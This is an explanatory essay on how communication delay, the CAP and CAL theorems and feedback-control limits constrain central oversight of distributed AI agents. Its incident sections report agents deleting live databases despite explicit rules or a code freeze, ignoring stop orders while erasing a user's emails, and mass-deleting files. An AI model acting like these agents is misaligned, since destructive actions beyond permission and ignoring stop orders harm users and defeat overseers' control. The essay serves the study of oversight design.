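# How Communication Delay Limits Central Control of Distributed AI Agents

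## What delay does to control from a centre

Communication delay limits how closely anyone can direct an AI agent from a distance, since a correction helps only if it arrives before the damage is final. Suppose an AI system in Toronto has to clear old temporary files from a company's servers and hands part of the job to a second AI system in Sydney. The Toronto system then receives a report that the Sydney system is deleting customer records, and sends an order to stop. How many records the order saves depends mostly on how long the deletions have been running and whether a copy exists elsewhere.

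Both systems are agents, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines as AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The one in Toronto is an orchestrator, which divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results, and the one in Sydney is a subagent, which carries out an assigned part. Claude Code, a coding agent, already works this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, each of its built-in subagents starts with the permission rules of the conversation that launched it, and most have fewer tools.

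Central control means that one party, the centre, decides what the agents do and can change that decision while they work. The centre may be a person, a team or another AI system. Autonomy is the amount of work an agent completes between points where someone can step in. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that the way a model is deployed determines this amount, so the same model can have a lot of autonomy in one product and hardly any in another. Oversight is broader than control. It includes watching, approving, interrupting and undoing what agents do, as well as examining the record later, and some of this remains possible after control is lost.

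### Where the time goes

Loop time runs from an event at the agent until a correction takes effect there. It has four parts:

loop time = travel of the report + queueing + decision + travel of the command

The delay is measured from the first wrong deletion, whether or not anyone has noticed it. If the Sydney subagent reports once a minute, it may not send the report until almost a minute after the deletion, and that wait counts as part of the reporting time in the total.

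Latency, the time a message takes to get from sender to receiver, can never be shorter than the distance divided by the speed of light. Light travels at 299,792 km per second in a vacuum and roughly 204,000 km per second in optical fibre, the figure that *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) uses. The one-way times below are distances divided by these speeds, and a loop takes at least twice as long.

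| Path | Distance | One-way signal time |
|---|---|---|
| Across a data centre | 200 m of fibre | about 1 microsecond |
| Between continents | 10,000 km of fibre | about 50 milliseconds |
| Earth to the Moon | about 384,000 km | about 1.3 seconds |
| Earth to Mars | about 55 to 400 million km | about 3 to 22 minutes |
| Earth to the nearest star | about 4.2 light years | over four years |

Spending more on a link does little to reduce delay once it is near the minimum set by the speed of light. *Optical Wireless Satellite Networks versus Optical Fiber Terrestrial Networks* (2021) gives the distance between Toronto and Sydney as 15,585 km along the Earth's surface. Light takes 76 milliseconds to travel that distance in fibre and 52 in a vacuum, so even a perfect link through empty space would save only about a third of the time. On a 1,328 km line between New York and Chicago, a better grade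 of glass cuts the round trip by 71 microseconds. The only way to reduce the delay below the minimum is to move the decision closer to the agent, which is already a form of delegation.

Most real delays are well above the minimum set by the speed of light, and money and staff can reduce the excess. *cISP* (2018) cites measurements in which fetching even a small amount of data over the internet typically took 37 times as long as light would need, and often more than 100 times. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015) traced about as much of the excess to the physical infrastructure as to the protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. These measurements are old, but a company can still reduce infrastructure delay by paying for straighter routes and protocol delay by keeping a connection open.

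Queueing and decision time often matter more than either. A report waits while the person who should read it deals with another one, a problem familiar to the remote staff who advise driverless taxis, and then that person has to understand it and choose what to do. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that in tests of CowPilot, a tool that lets a person and an agent share a task in a web browser, human intervention took an average of 23.9 seconds in standard tasks and 13.8 seconds in tasks the participants chose themselves. Although these people were already working alongside the agent, even the shorter average is about 90 times as long as light takes to travel through fibre from Toronto to Sydney and back. For agents on Earth, and even on the Moon, a human centre is slow mainly because people are slow. For agents at Mars, the main cause is the signal's travel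 time, which hiring more people cannot shorten.

### The basic test

Time to harm is the time from the start of a wrong action until nobody can undo its effect. Central correction works only if loop time is shorter than time to harm.

An incident of April 24, 2026 supplies numbers for an action with no undo. The coding agent Cursor, running a model from Anthropic, was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a block of stored data, which turned out to hold the company's live database. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Put a human supervisor in Toronto and the agent in Sydney, and assume an empty queue and the quicker of the two decision times:

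0.08 + 0 + 13.8 + 0.08 ≈ 14 seconds

The correction arrives five seconds late. An automatic supervisor that decided in two seconds would be fast enough in theory, but it might well fail in practice too. The agent destroyed the data with a single call to Railway, which hosted it, and there is nothing left to interrupt once such a call has gone through.

The same deletion is much easier to correct when it can be undone. Customers who deleted a volume (a block of stored data) by hand on Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Software that sent the same instruction directly got no such window, as a Railway employee confirmed to another customer that April in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48 hours to instructions from software. With that window, a report could sit in a queue for twelve hours overnight,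 a team could argue about it for another hour, and there would still be 35 hours left to correct the mistake. Railway lengthened the time to harm from seconds to two days, which is often easier than shortening the loop time.

One action can have several effects, each with its own time to harm. Railway later restored the PocketOS data from its own disaster backups, so the data loss proved reversible. But by then customers were arriving to collect cars and some rental firms could not find their bookings, a disruption that restoring the data could not undo.

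Harm can also build up gradually, in which case a late correction still has some value. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relays a developer's account, since removed from Reddit, of Claude Code deleting 48,218 files from a live project in September 2026. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent mistook links to other folders for the folders themselves and followed them into the working files. At a steady pace, that is about 470 files a second, so a 14-second loop would have stopped the deletion after about 6,500 files and a 24-second loop after about 11,000. Either loop would have saved most of the files, though not the first.

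A control loop closes only when the correction takes effect, and an order can arrive in time but change nothing. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, watched the agent OpenClaw begin to delete the emails in her inbox. She sent it instant messages ordering it to stop, but it kept deleting them (Krebs on Security, 2026). "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026); she had to run to the computer the agent was using. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

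*Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, from a small security blog called The CyberSec Guru, describes a case that deserves some caution because it draws on the user's own report. On July 19, 2026, an agent clearing a cache for the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, started a command that went on to erase whole drives. The agent recognised the error and tried to kill the process, but an automatic safety check blocked it twice because it treated killing processes as interference with the user's work. The deletion ran for about four minutes, until the user shut the system down by hand. The failure occurred because the agent on the spot lacked the authority to carry out the right decision, not because of distance.

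Among 695 reported incidents with AI systems, Wang and colleagues found 60 in which people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it. In 54 of those, the agent was working with high autonomy. In 42 incidents, someone tried to stop the system or hand over to a human but did not regain control. These counts include only what journalists and others happened to report, so they are weak evidence of how common such failures are in use.

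### Three choices when the test fails

When loop time exceeds time to harm, a designer can make the agent wait for permission, let it act within limits set beforehand, or let it act freely.

An agent that needs approval for every action waits the full loop time before each one. Ten approvals at 24 seconds each take four minutes, which is easily acceptable for a file clean-up. Ten approvals sent from Earth to Mars and back take between one hour and more than seven in signal travel alone. Waiting is also safe only if nothing gets worse in the meantime. Work on customer records can wait until morning, but a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a crash while it waits.

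Limits set in advance let part of the centre's judgement be applied where the agent acts, without a message from the centre. Railway's 48-hour window is one such limit, and a cap on how many files an agent may delete in an hour is another. Cursor describes combining limits like these with an automatic classifier in its own product. Lists of permitted commands and sandboxes (closed-off environments in which mistakes cannot spread) cover many actions, and the classifier reviews most of the others. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the agent an explanation, so the agent can often find a safer route without interrupting the user. Users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode. These figures come from Cursor, and they measure how often the system blocks actions or interrupts users, not how often it lets a harmful action through.

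A limit of this kind has to be enforced from outside the agent. PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into the agent's configuration, and the agent deleted the database anyway. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted another founder's database during a freeze, when he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude that a prohibition typed into a prompt is a request the agent weighs against other requests. The PocketOS agent used a credential that allowed it to delete live data, and a credential without that permission would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent decided.

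An agent that acts freely follows its own judgement, guided only by its training and instructions. The case for this is strongest when waiting is harmful and nobody can list the right actions in advance. It has a further drawback when several agents share a task, because each may keep acting on orders that the centre has since changed. Distributed-systems engineers call this the trade-off between consistency and availability.

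The choice among the three depends on how much harm waiting would do, how easily someone can undo a mistake, and how far the designer trusts the agent's judgement, as well as on the delay. Suppose the Sydney subagent has the same 14-second loop in every case. It can wait before deleting a customer's records, since nothing requires the deletion in the next minute. It can move suspected junk to a holding folder under a standing limit, because someone can move the files back. If it sees an intruder copying the records, 14 seconds may be too long, and the designer might want it to cut the connection at once.

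People also give agents autonomy when distance doesn't require it. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops or its user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, though users could have stepped in at any moment. Many other deployed systems get less autonomy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Convenience and trust explain such differences better than communication delay does.

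### Approval, interruption and review

Human supervision takes three forms, and delay affects each of them differently.

When a person must approve each action, the agent waits for an answer before acting. Delay then slows the work without making it less safe, provided that waiting is harmless and the person actually reviews the request. That review tends to lapse. Wang and colleagues note that approval can become a rubber stamp, and long tasks make it tedious. In Anthropic's data, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and in 67% on complex ones.

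Supervision with a power to interrupt lets the agent proceed while someone watches. The basic test applies in full here. Experienced users seem to prefer this form. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), against 5% for beginners. However, half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, so a supervisor who needs 24 seconds to step in has to be watching from the start. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds conditions besides time, including whether the supervisor understands the situation and has permission to act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that emergency switches will work at all where agents and their subagents interact faster than people can follow.

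Reviewing an action afterwards cannot prevent it, but a reviewer can still undo it if it is reversible and change what the agent may do next time. That may be enough for most of what agents do at present, since Anthropic judged only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions to be irreversible. This estimate should be treated with caution because the company's own model classified the actions and looked at each one in isolation, which would miss harm that builds up over a sequence. Even if the estimate is accurate, reviewers could not have undone about 8,000 actions in the sample. Wang and colleagues describe an irreversible action at a financial services firm, where a request that looked like routine administration led an agent to export 45,000 customer records. The firm's log recorded the export only after the data had left.

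## The CAP theorem and orders that arrive late

Suppose the company with agents in Toronto and Sydney keeps a list of what the agents may do, with one copy at each site. An agent checks the nearer copy before it acts, which takes about a millisecond. Checking the other copy would take at least 152 milliseconds. An employee in Toronto notices that the clean-up has reached customer records and changes the entry for deleting files from "allowed" to "forbidden". At that moment the link between the sites breaks. Both sites keep running but cannot exchange messages, which engineers call a partition. Then an agent in Sydney checks whether it may delete a file.

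The software in Sydney can answer "allowed", which is out of date, or it can wait for the link to return, which leaves the agent idle. Database engineers have faced this choice for decades, and computer scientists have proved that no software can avoid it.

### Brewer's conjecture and its proof

Brewer (2000) described the general form of the problem in *Towards Robust Distributed Systems*, the slides of a keynote talk. He asserted that a system that shares data can have at most two of three desirable properties: consistency, availability and tolerance to partitions. The initials gave the claim its name, CAP. In one of his examples, databases give up availability by shutting out the smaller side of a broken network. In another, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses gives up consistency, so some visitors may fail to reach a site that has moved until their copies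 of the old address expire.

Gilbert and Lynch proved the conjecture in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), after defining the three properties precisely. A consistent system behaves as if a single computer handled all requests one at a time, so anyone who asks after a change is complete gets the new value. In an available system, every working computer eventually answers every request it receives, though the definition sets no time limit. A system tolerates partitions if both guarantees hold no matter how many messages the network loses.

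The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the software for the permission list is always consistent and always available, and consider two runs of it, both with the link down.

In the quiet run, nobody changes the list. The Sydney agent asks whether it may delete a file. Availability requires the software to answer, and the only correct answer is "allowed".

In the changed run, the employee in Toronto sets the entry to "forbidden". Because the software is available, it has to accept and confirm the change in Toronto, even though no message about it can reach Sydney. The Sydney agent then asks its question. No message has crossed the link in either run, so the software in Sydney has received the same inputs in both and gives the same answer, "allowed". But the change was complete before the agent asked, so a consistent system would have answered "forbidden". This contradicts the assumption, so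 no such software can exist.

The argument applies to any software that works only from what it has received, so a faster computer or a better protocol makes no difference. Gilbert and Lynch point out in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (2012) that a cut-off server cannot tell which change the other side made, no matter how long it waits.

A late order causes the same trouble as a lost one. Gilbert and Lynch also proved that if messages can take any length of time and the computers have no clocks, software that always answers will sometimes give an outdated answer, even if every message eventually arrives. When the Sydney agent asks, the software can't tell whether an order is delayed or lost.

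Clocks help somewhat. Suppose every message arrives within 100 ms or is lost, and processing takes 5 ms. The Sydney software can then pass each question to Toronto and wait 205 ms, enough time for the round trip and processing. If a reply comes, the agent gets the current entry. Otherwise, a message must have been lost, and the software uses the last entry it received. Answers are therefore out of date only when the network has lost messages. Gilbert and Lynch also describe a version in which the central computer keeps rebroadcasting the latest entry, which limits how long answers can stay out of date after a repair. If Toronto rebroadcast every ten seconds, the Sydney copy would be correct shortly after the first ten seconds of normal service, though there would be no limit on how old the entry could become while the link was down.

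### The trouble with "pick two of three"

Designers can't choose whether a network breaks, only how their software responds when it breaks. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (Lee, Bateni and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Brewer made this point in a 2012 retrospective. He was correcting the common summary of the theorem as "pick two of three", which suggests that a designer could choose consistency and availability and do without tolerance to partitions.

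A system can also choose between consistency and availability separately for each action. Gilbert and Lynch describe large systems whose parts make different trade-offs, and Brewer had already noted in 2000 that real internet services mix parts with strict and loose consistency. Inktomi was strict about user profiles and logs because its revenue depended on them. During a partition, the Sydney site could refuse all deletions and still let agents read files or move junk to a holding folder. Some requests need no coordination at all. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of a service that returns the first 100 decimal places of π, which can keep running on both sides of a broken link however long the break lasts.

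The designer partly decides what counts as a partition. Lee and colleagues suggest defining it as a delay so long that the software stops trying to get through. By that definition, if the Sydney software waits only 50 ms for a reply from Toronto, it will treat a healthy link as broken every time.

Consistency also adds delay when nothing is broken. In *Consistency Tradeoffs in Modern Distributed Database System Design*, Abadi (2012) argues that the trade-off between consistency and latency has shaped several well-known databases more directly than CAP has. His PACELC formula combines the two. If there is a partition (P), a system chooses between availability (A) and consistency (C); else (E), it chooses between latency (L) and consistency (C). In a discussion published by the database company ScyllaDB (2024), he said that anyone who wants consistency has to "pay in latency".

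If the Sydney agent checks the permission list in Toronto before each of 1,000 deletions, one after another, signal travel alone takes 152 seconds. Checking a local copy takes about one second in total, but any check may rely on an entry that somebody in Toronto has just changed. The company faces this tradeoff every working day, whereas it may go months without a partition.

### Which orders can safely arrive in any order

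Many systems provide only eventual consistency, in which copies may differ for a while but agree once updates stop and all messages have arrived. Lee and colleagues note that if the updates never stop, such a system may never be consistent.

Whether the copies agree in the end depends on how they combine updates. Lee and colleagues use the example of a bank account with cash machines in several places. If the account starts empty, a deposit of $100 and two withdrawals of $20 each leave $60 in any order, because the machines only add and subtract. Order matters if the bank refuses overdrafts. A machine that receives a withdrawal before the deposit then rejects the withdrawal and ends up with a different balance from a machine that receives the deposit first.

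Some of the messages that agents exchange have the same effect whichever arrives first. Each site can add to a count of deleted files, or to a list of files that nobody may touch, and end up with the same result. "Stop" and "continue" don't work this way because each replaces the order before it. Suppose Toronto sends "stop" at 2:00 and "continue" at 2:05, and a fault delays the stop by ten minutes on its way to one of two servers in Sydney. If each server obeys whatever arrived last, that server will stay stopped while the other keeps running, even though both have received both orders.

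The usual remedy is to attach the time of sending to each order and have the servers follow the one sent last, regardless of when it arrives. Both servers then end up on "continue". However, this depends on accurate clocks. If a supervisor whose clock is three seconds slow orders a stop two seconds after a colleague ordered the work to continue, the stop carries the earlier time, so the servers follow the order to continue. Ordinary synchronisation over the internet is designed to keep clocks within a few milliseconds of each other, so this should be rare.

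It may be safer to let "stop" override "continue" regardless of their timestamps. Copies that follow this rule agree whatever order the messages arrive in, but no "continue" could restart the work. One fix is to number every stop and make each "continue" name the stop it cancels. An agent then works only if it has a cancellation for every stop it has received, and the cancellation can arrive before the stop.

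Messages can also mislead when an earlier one is missing. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Sally writes on an online bulletin board that her son is missing, and then that he has been found. Joe replies, "That's good news". A reader whose copy of the board lacks the second post will conclude that Joe is glad the boy is missing. Causal consistency prevents this by requiring that no copy show an effect before its cause. An agent that received "yes, delete them" before the message explaining which files were meant would be in a similar position, and might do much more damage.

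Eventual agreement may not be enough for agents. *Maxwait* (Paladino, Li and Lee, 2026) distinguishes eventual consistency from a stricter kind, in which all copies pass through the same sequence of states. The difference matters because agents act before the copies reach their final state. A bank can correct a wrong balance later, but changing the Sydney copy to "forbidden" at 2:15 doesn't restore the files an agent deleted at 2:10.

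### Putting numbers on the trade-off

By the CAP theorem, a system cut in two has to give something up. Lee and colleagues worked out how much, in a result they call the CAL theorem, with L for latency in place of P for partition. It relates four quantities, all of them lengths of time. In the running case, with changes made in Toronto and requests made in Sydney, they are:

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
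|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | C | The largest gap between the timestamp of a change in Toronto and the timestamp under which Sydney applies it |
| Unavailability | A | The longest time between a request in Sydney and the moment the software there processes it |
| Apparent latency | L | The longest time from a change in Toronto, by the Toronto clock, to its arrival in Sydney, by the Sydney clock |
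| Processing offset | O | The longest time Sydney has to hold a change made in Sydney, in case one with an earlier timestamp is still on its way |

Apparent latency includes network latency, computing time and any disagreement between the clocks, because they are indistinguishable at the receiving site. A clock that is two seconds off can therefore do as much harm as a two-second delay.

For two sites, the theorem gives the worst case as

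A = max(O, L − C)

With more sites, L − C takes its largest value over all the sites that can send changes. Written out for site *i*, with *j* running over the sites:

Aᵢ = max(Oᵢ, maxⱼ(Lᵢⱼ − Cᵢⱼ))

Suppose the Sydney agent asks its question at noon, and a change takes up to 200 ms to arrive. If the answer must reflect every change made in Toronto up to noon, the software has to wait until 200 ms past noon, because a change made at noon could take that long to arrive. If the company accepts information that is 100 ms old, the software needs only the changes made up to 100 ms before noon. The last of these arrives by 100 ms past noon, so the wait is halved. The processing offset can be zero in a simple system like this one, and the table below assumes it is.

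| Apparent latency | Accepted inconsistency | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 0 | 200 ms |
| 200 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| 200 ms | 200 ms | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 0 | 10 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 200 ms | 9 minutes 59.8 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 0 |
| No limit (partition) | Any fixed amount | No limit |

With a delay of 200 ms, the company can have both orders that are almost current and a wait that hardly anyone would notice. An agent on Mars, where a signal can take ten minutes to arrive, must either wait ten minutes before every action the list governs or act on orders up to ten minutes old.

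Old orders are often still the right ones. If the centre changes the list once a month, an action at a random moment has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of falling within the ten minutes when the agent's copy is wrong. But this figure understates the risk for stop orders, because they are sent when an agent is already doing damage and ten more minutes of the old permission does the most harm.

Lee and colleagues also built two ways of managing the trade-off into Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating programs on several computers. Under centralised coordination, a controller tracks the progress of every site, and a site may process an event only after the controller confirms that no earlier event is still to come. If the link breaks, the site waits for confirmation, so inconsistency stays within the chosen bound but unavailability grows for as long as the partition lasts. Under decentralised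 coordination, each site waits for a set time by its own clock, then assumes that no message is coming and goes ahead. This keeps unavailability bounded, but the site's information can become as old as the partition is long.

The better coordination method depends on the consequences of waiting. Lee, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems*, compare a car's brakes with a road junction. The brakes respond to the driver's pedal and to a camera system that detects pedestrians. They must obey the pedal at once, even if the camera's latest report hasn't arrived, so decentralised coordination suits them. The theorem also limits where the image analysis can run. The design accepts camera data that is 10 ms old and gives the brakes a 3 ms deadline, so image analysis, network delay and clock error must together take slightly less than 13 ms,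 to leave time for processing the pedal signal. This almost certainly rules out a distant data centre.

At the junction, a roadside computer gives each self-driving car a time slot for crossing. Under this centralised method, the cars stop if messages stop. They should, because two cars that disagree about whose turn it is may collide.

Lee and colleagues warn of an easily overlooked failure at the junction. Under decentralised coordination, a message that arrives too late triggers a fault-handling routine. If the network fails completely, no message arrives, so the routine never runs and each car carries on with whatever information it has. Likewise, if the link to Sydney broke, a subagent there could keep deleting files without any sign of trouble. Regular messages from Toronto, even empty ones, would help, because the subagent's software could treat a missing one as a warning.

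The newer mechanism from Paladino and colleagues lets a designer set a separate maximum wait for each component. One of their examples is a remotely controlled aircraft door that inflates an evacuation slide if it opens while armed. A camera has to confirm that the boarding ramp is in place before the system disarms the door. If the confirmation is missing, the system should wait as long as it takes. Similarly, the Sydney software could wait without limit before it lets an agent delete customer records, but only 200 ms before it lets one move a file to a holding folder.

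### Orders that both sides must carry out together

A stop order helps as soon as it reaches one agent, but some other orders do harm unless all the agents carry them out together. Suppose the two sites would corrupt each other's data unless they switched to a new record format at the same time. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, which goes back to a 1978 text by Gray. In it, two allied generals can win only if they attack together, and they communicate through messengers whom the enemy may capture.

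General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A cannot safely attack yet, because the messenger may not have arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. If the enemy captures this second messenger, A will stay put and B will attack alone, so B cannot safely attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A would not know whether that message arrived. As *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains, each further pair of acknowledgements adds a level of "A knows that B knows". Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so no finite exchange of messages can produce it.

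Halpern and Moses proved in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990) that under any correct plan, the generals attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also proved that where delivery isn't guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without any messages, a result that *Common knowledge revisited* restates. Since the generals start without a plan to attack, they can never safely attack.

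There is also a simpler argument for the same conclusion. Suppose some exchange of messages made a joint attack safe, and take the shortest such exchange. The enemy may capture the last messenger. The general who sent him would never find out, and so attacks whether or not the message arrives. The other general must then also attack without it, or the sender would sometimes attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the exchange would work without it, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest.

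This result rules out certainty, but most companies can operate without it. If each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, three independent copies will all be lost only once in a million times. A partition, however, stops all three at once. If messages always arrived within an hour and the clocks agreed, Toronto could send an order at midnight to switch at 2 a.m., and both sites could rely on it. But no real network can guarantee that every message will arrive within a fixed time.

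It is usually better to design the change so that one side can safely go first. For example, Sydney could accept both record formats for a week, and Toronto could switch once Sydney confirmed it was ready. If the confirmation got lost, Toronto would keep using the old format and nothing would break.

Stopping an agent doesn't require common knowledge, but the employee in Toronto would still like to know whether the order worked. If no reply comes from Sydney, either the order or the reply may have been lost. Leases, which are permissions that expire unless renewed, avoid part of this problem because a cut-off agent loses its permission without receiving a message.

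### From databases to agents

These results apply to agents if "consistent" means "acts on the latest order" and "available" means "keeps acting". An agent cut off from its centre cannot keep doing things that the centre might forbid and also be certain that it is obeying the latest order. Each step of the proof still holds when the agent deletes a file instead of answering "allowed", provided that it can learn of a new order only through messages.

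An agent therefore gives up availability if it waits for permission and consistency if it acts freely. Limits set in advance ease this tradeoff because fewer actions then depend on the latest order.

The comparison with databases has limits. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) survey how ideas from computer systems, including CAP, carry over to systems built on language models, and they warn that these analogies do not yet amount to a theory. They separate the model, whose output is probabilistic, from the conventional software that controls what it may do. The permission list and a program that checks it before every deletion are conventional software, so the theorems apply to them directly. The theorems apply to the model's behavior only to the extent that it reliably follows its orders.

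An agent may not follow an order even when it arrives with no delay. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails carried on after she had told it to stop. Two agents can also hold identical copies of the latest order and still act differently, for instance if one takes "old files" to include last month's invoices and the other doesn't. A database whose copies matched in this way would count as perfectly consistent. Designers can't calculate how often such misreadings happen, so they would have to measure it in experiments on teams of language models.

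The theorems also leave out the time before an order exists. Suppose the Sydney agent waits 200 ms before each deletion, long enough to receive any change already made in Toronto. It always acts on the latest order, so its inconsistency is zero. But if the employee takes 14 seconds to notice the damage and decide what to do, the agent keeps deleting customer records during those 14 seconds because nobody has changed the list yet. To include this delay, a designer would have to count the employee's 14 seconds as computing time, which raises the apparent latency from 200 ms to more than 14 seconds.

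A capable agent may also be able to predict what the centre would order. In the proof, the two runs look the same from Sydney because only a message could reveal the change. But if the agent can see that the files contain customer records, it has the same evidence that alarmed the employee and can stop without waiting for an order. Sometimes it will stop when nobody has forbidden the deletion, but that mistake is easy to correct.

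The theorem still holds, because the agent can predict an order incorrectly. If it predicted its orders correctly 95% of the time, it would get 50 out of every 1,000 decisions wrong during a partition. That could be acceptable for sorting temporary files but far too many for deleting customer records. Better judgement would reduce the number of errors, but only where the agent can find out the reason for the order locally. If a customer phones the Toronto office and asks the company to keep some records for a court case, the agent in Sydney would have no way of knowing that it shouldn't delete them.

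## Vehicles in formation: central and local steering under delay

Many corrections are a matter of degree, whereas a permission list either allows an action or forbids it. Suppose self-driving trucks travel in a convoy with 20-metre gaps, and a computer adjusts each truck's speed based on the measured gap in front of it. The software in Sydney could wait for newer information, a choice the CAL theorem quantifies. The trucks' computer has to act on old measurements because the trucks keep moving, and a strong correction based on an old measurement can do more harm than the original error.

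### Why old measurements cause overshoot

Feedback control measures an error and applies a correction that depends on it. In the simplest kind, the correction is proportional to the error. Suppose the gap in front of a truck is 10 metres too long and the strength of the correction, k, is 1 per second. The truck then drives 10 metres per second faster than the one ahead. When the gap is only 5 metres too long, the truck drives 5 metres per second faster. Without delay, the error shrinks smoothly towards zero.

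With a delay of one second, the computer still receives an error of 10 metres for the first second, so the truck closes the whole 10 metres. The gap is then correct, but the latest measurement is a second old and still shows the 10-metre error, so the truck keeps closing. A second later the gap is 5 metres too short. The truck falls back until the gap is about 2.4 metres too long, and the swings then die out. With a delay of two seconds and the same k, the gap becomes 15 metres too short and then 21 metres too long. The next swing would be wider than the gap itself, so the trucks collide.

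If x(t) is the error at time t and d is the delay, the rule is

x′(t) = −k · x(t − d)

where x′ is the rate at which the error changes. The delay here is the whole loop time. The system is stable, meaning that the error dies out, only if

0 < k · d < π/2 ≈ 1.57

A negative k would push the error in the wrong direction. At the upper limit for k, the error swings forever at the same size. Suppose it follows cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast it swings. Its rate of change is then −ω sin(ωt), and the rule sets this equal to −k cos(ωt − ωd). A sine is a cosine that comes a quarter of a cycle later, so the two sides match if k = ω and ωd = π/2, which gives k · d = π/2. At this limit, each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. A stronger correction or a longer delay makes the swings grow.

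According to *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020), the error always swings around zero as it shrinks if k · d is between 1/e (about 0.37) and π/2 (about 1.57). Below 1/e, it can die away without overshooting. A small increase in delay can push k · d past the upper limit. *Control Theory Tutorial* plots a system of this kind with k = 5. It settles with a delay of 0.25 seconds (k · d = 1.25) but not with 0.33 seconds (k · d = 1.65).

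The strongest usable correction is therefore π/(2d). The table gives it for two delays, together with two gentler settings:

| Delay | No overshoot up to | Best against random disturbances | Stable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | k = 1.5 per second | k = 3.0 per second | k = 6.3 per second |
| 20 minutes | k = 1.1 per hour | k = 2.2 per hour | k = 4.7 per hour |

A signal can travel from Toronto to Sydney and back in a quarter of a second, with a tenth of a second left for computing. With that delay, a controller can correct a 10-metre error at up to 63 metres per second, faster than any truck could move, so the delay hardly matters. When a computer on Earth steers vehicles at Mars and signals take ten minutes each way, the delay is twenty minutes, and the controller can correct the same error at less than 1.3 centimetres per second.

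The middle column applies when disturbances such as wind and slopes keep acting on the vehicles. A correction that is too weak lets the disturbances add up, and one that is too strong amplifies them. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato, 2021) puts the best k at about 0.74/d. Even at that setting, the variance of the error (its average square) grows in proportion to the delay. Raising the delay from a quarter of a second to 20 minutes multiplies the variance by 4,800 and the typical error by about 69.

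Some errors also grow by themselves, like the tilt of a pole balanced on end. Ballotta, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Communication Delays* that if such an error grows at rate a when left alone, a correction proportional to the delayed measurement can stabilise it only if a · d is below 1. With a delay of 20 minutes, no choice of k works if the error doubles in less than about 14 minutes. A controller that remembers its recent commands and predicts their effects can stabilise errors that grow somewhat faster, if its model of the vehicle is good. Otherwise the designer has to move the controller closer or slow the task down. *Emergent Behavior Is Robust to Communication Delays* (2026) shows that networked agents can tolerate delay if the whole system evolves more slowly, which for a convoy would mean more gradual manoeuvres.

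### Steering by neighbours or by everyone

A truck can steer using information about the vehicles next to it or about the whole convoy. The convoy-wide information helps because a truck that knows the front of the convoy is braking can slow down before the gap ahead of it starts to shrink. But that information may take longer to collect.

In *Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?*, Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato (2023) worked out when the wider view is worth the extra delay. They model agents that try to agree on a common value while random disturbances push them apart. For vehicles, the value could be each one's position relative to its assigned place. In the single-integrator model, a command sets an agent's speed, as in the truck example. In the double-integrator model, a command sets the acceleration, which is closer to how a real vehicle works, and each agent also knows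 its own speed without delay.

The agents form a ring, and each one receives measurements from the n nearest agents on either side. All the measurements arrive with the same delay, which increases with n. This is realistic if the agents share a radio channel of fixed capacity, or if messages travel from agent to agent in several hops. For each n, the researchers calculated the best correction strengths and compared the variance of the remaining disagreement. "Centralized" in the paper's title means that every agent uses measurements from all the others, not that a single computer controls them.

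In a ring of 50 single-integrator agents, where each agent listened to n neighbours on each side and the delay grew in proportion to n, the best choice was n = 2. For double-integrator agents, listening only to the nearest neighbour on each side was best, though this result relies on an approximation. In a randomly generated network, the best range was two hops.

The formula for single-integrator agents on a ring shows how fast delay must grow for this to happen:

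variance = f(n) × C(n)

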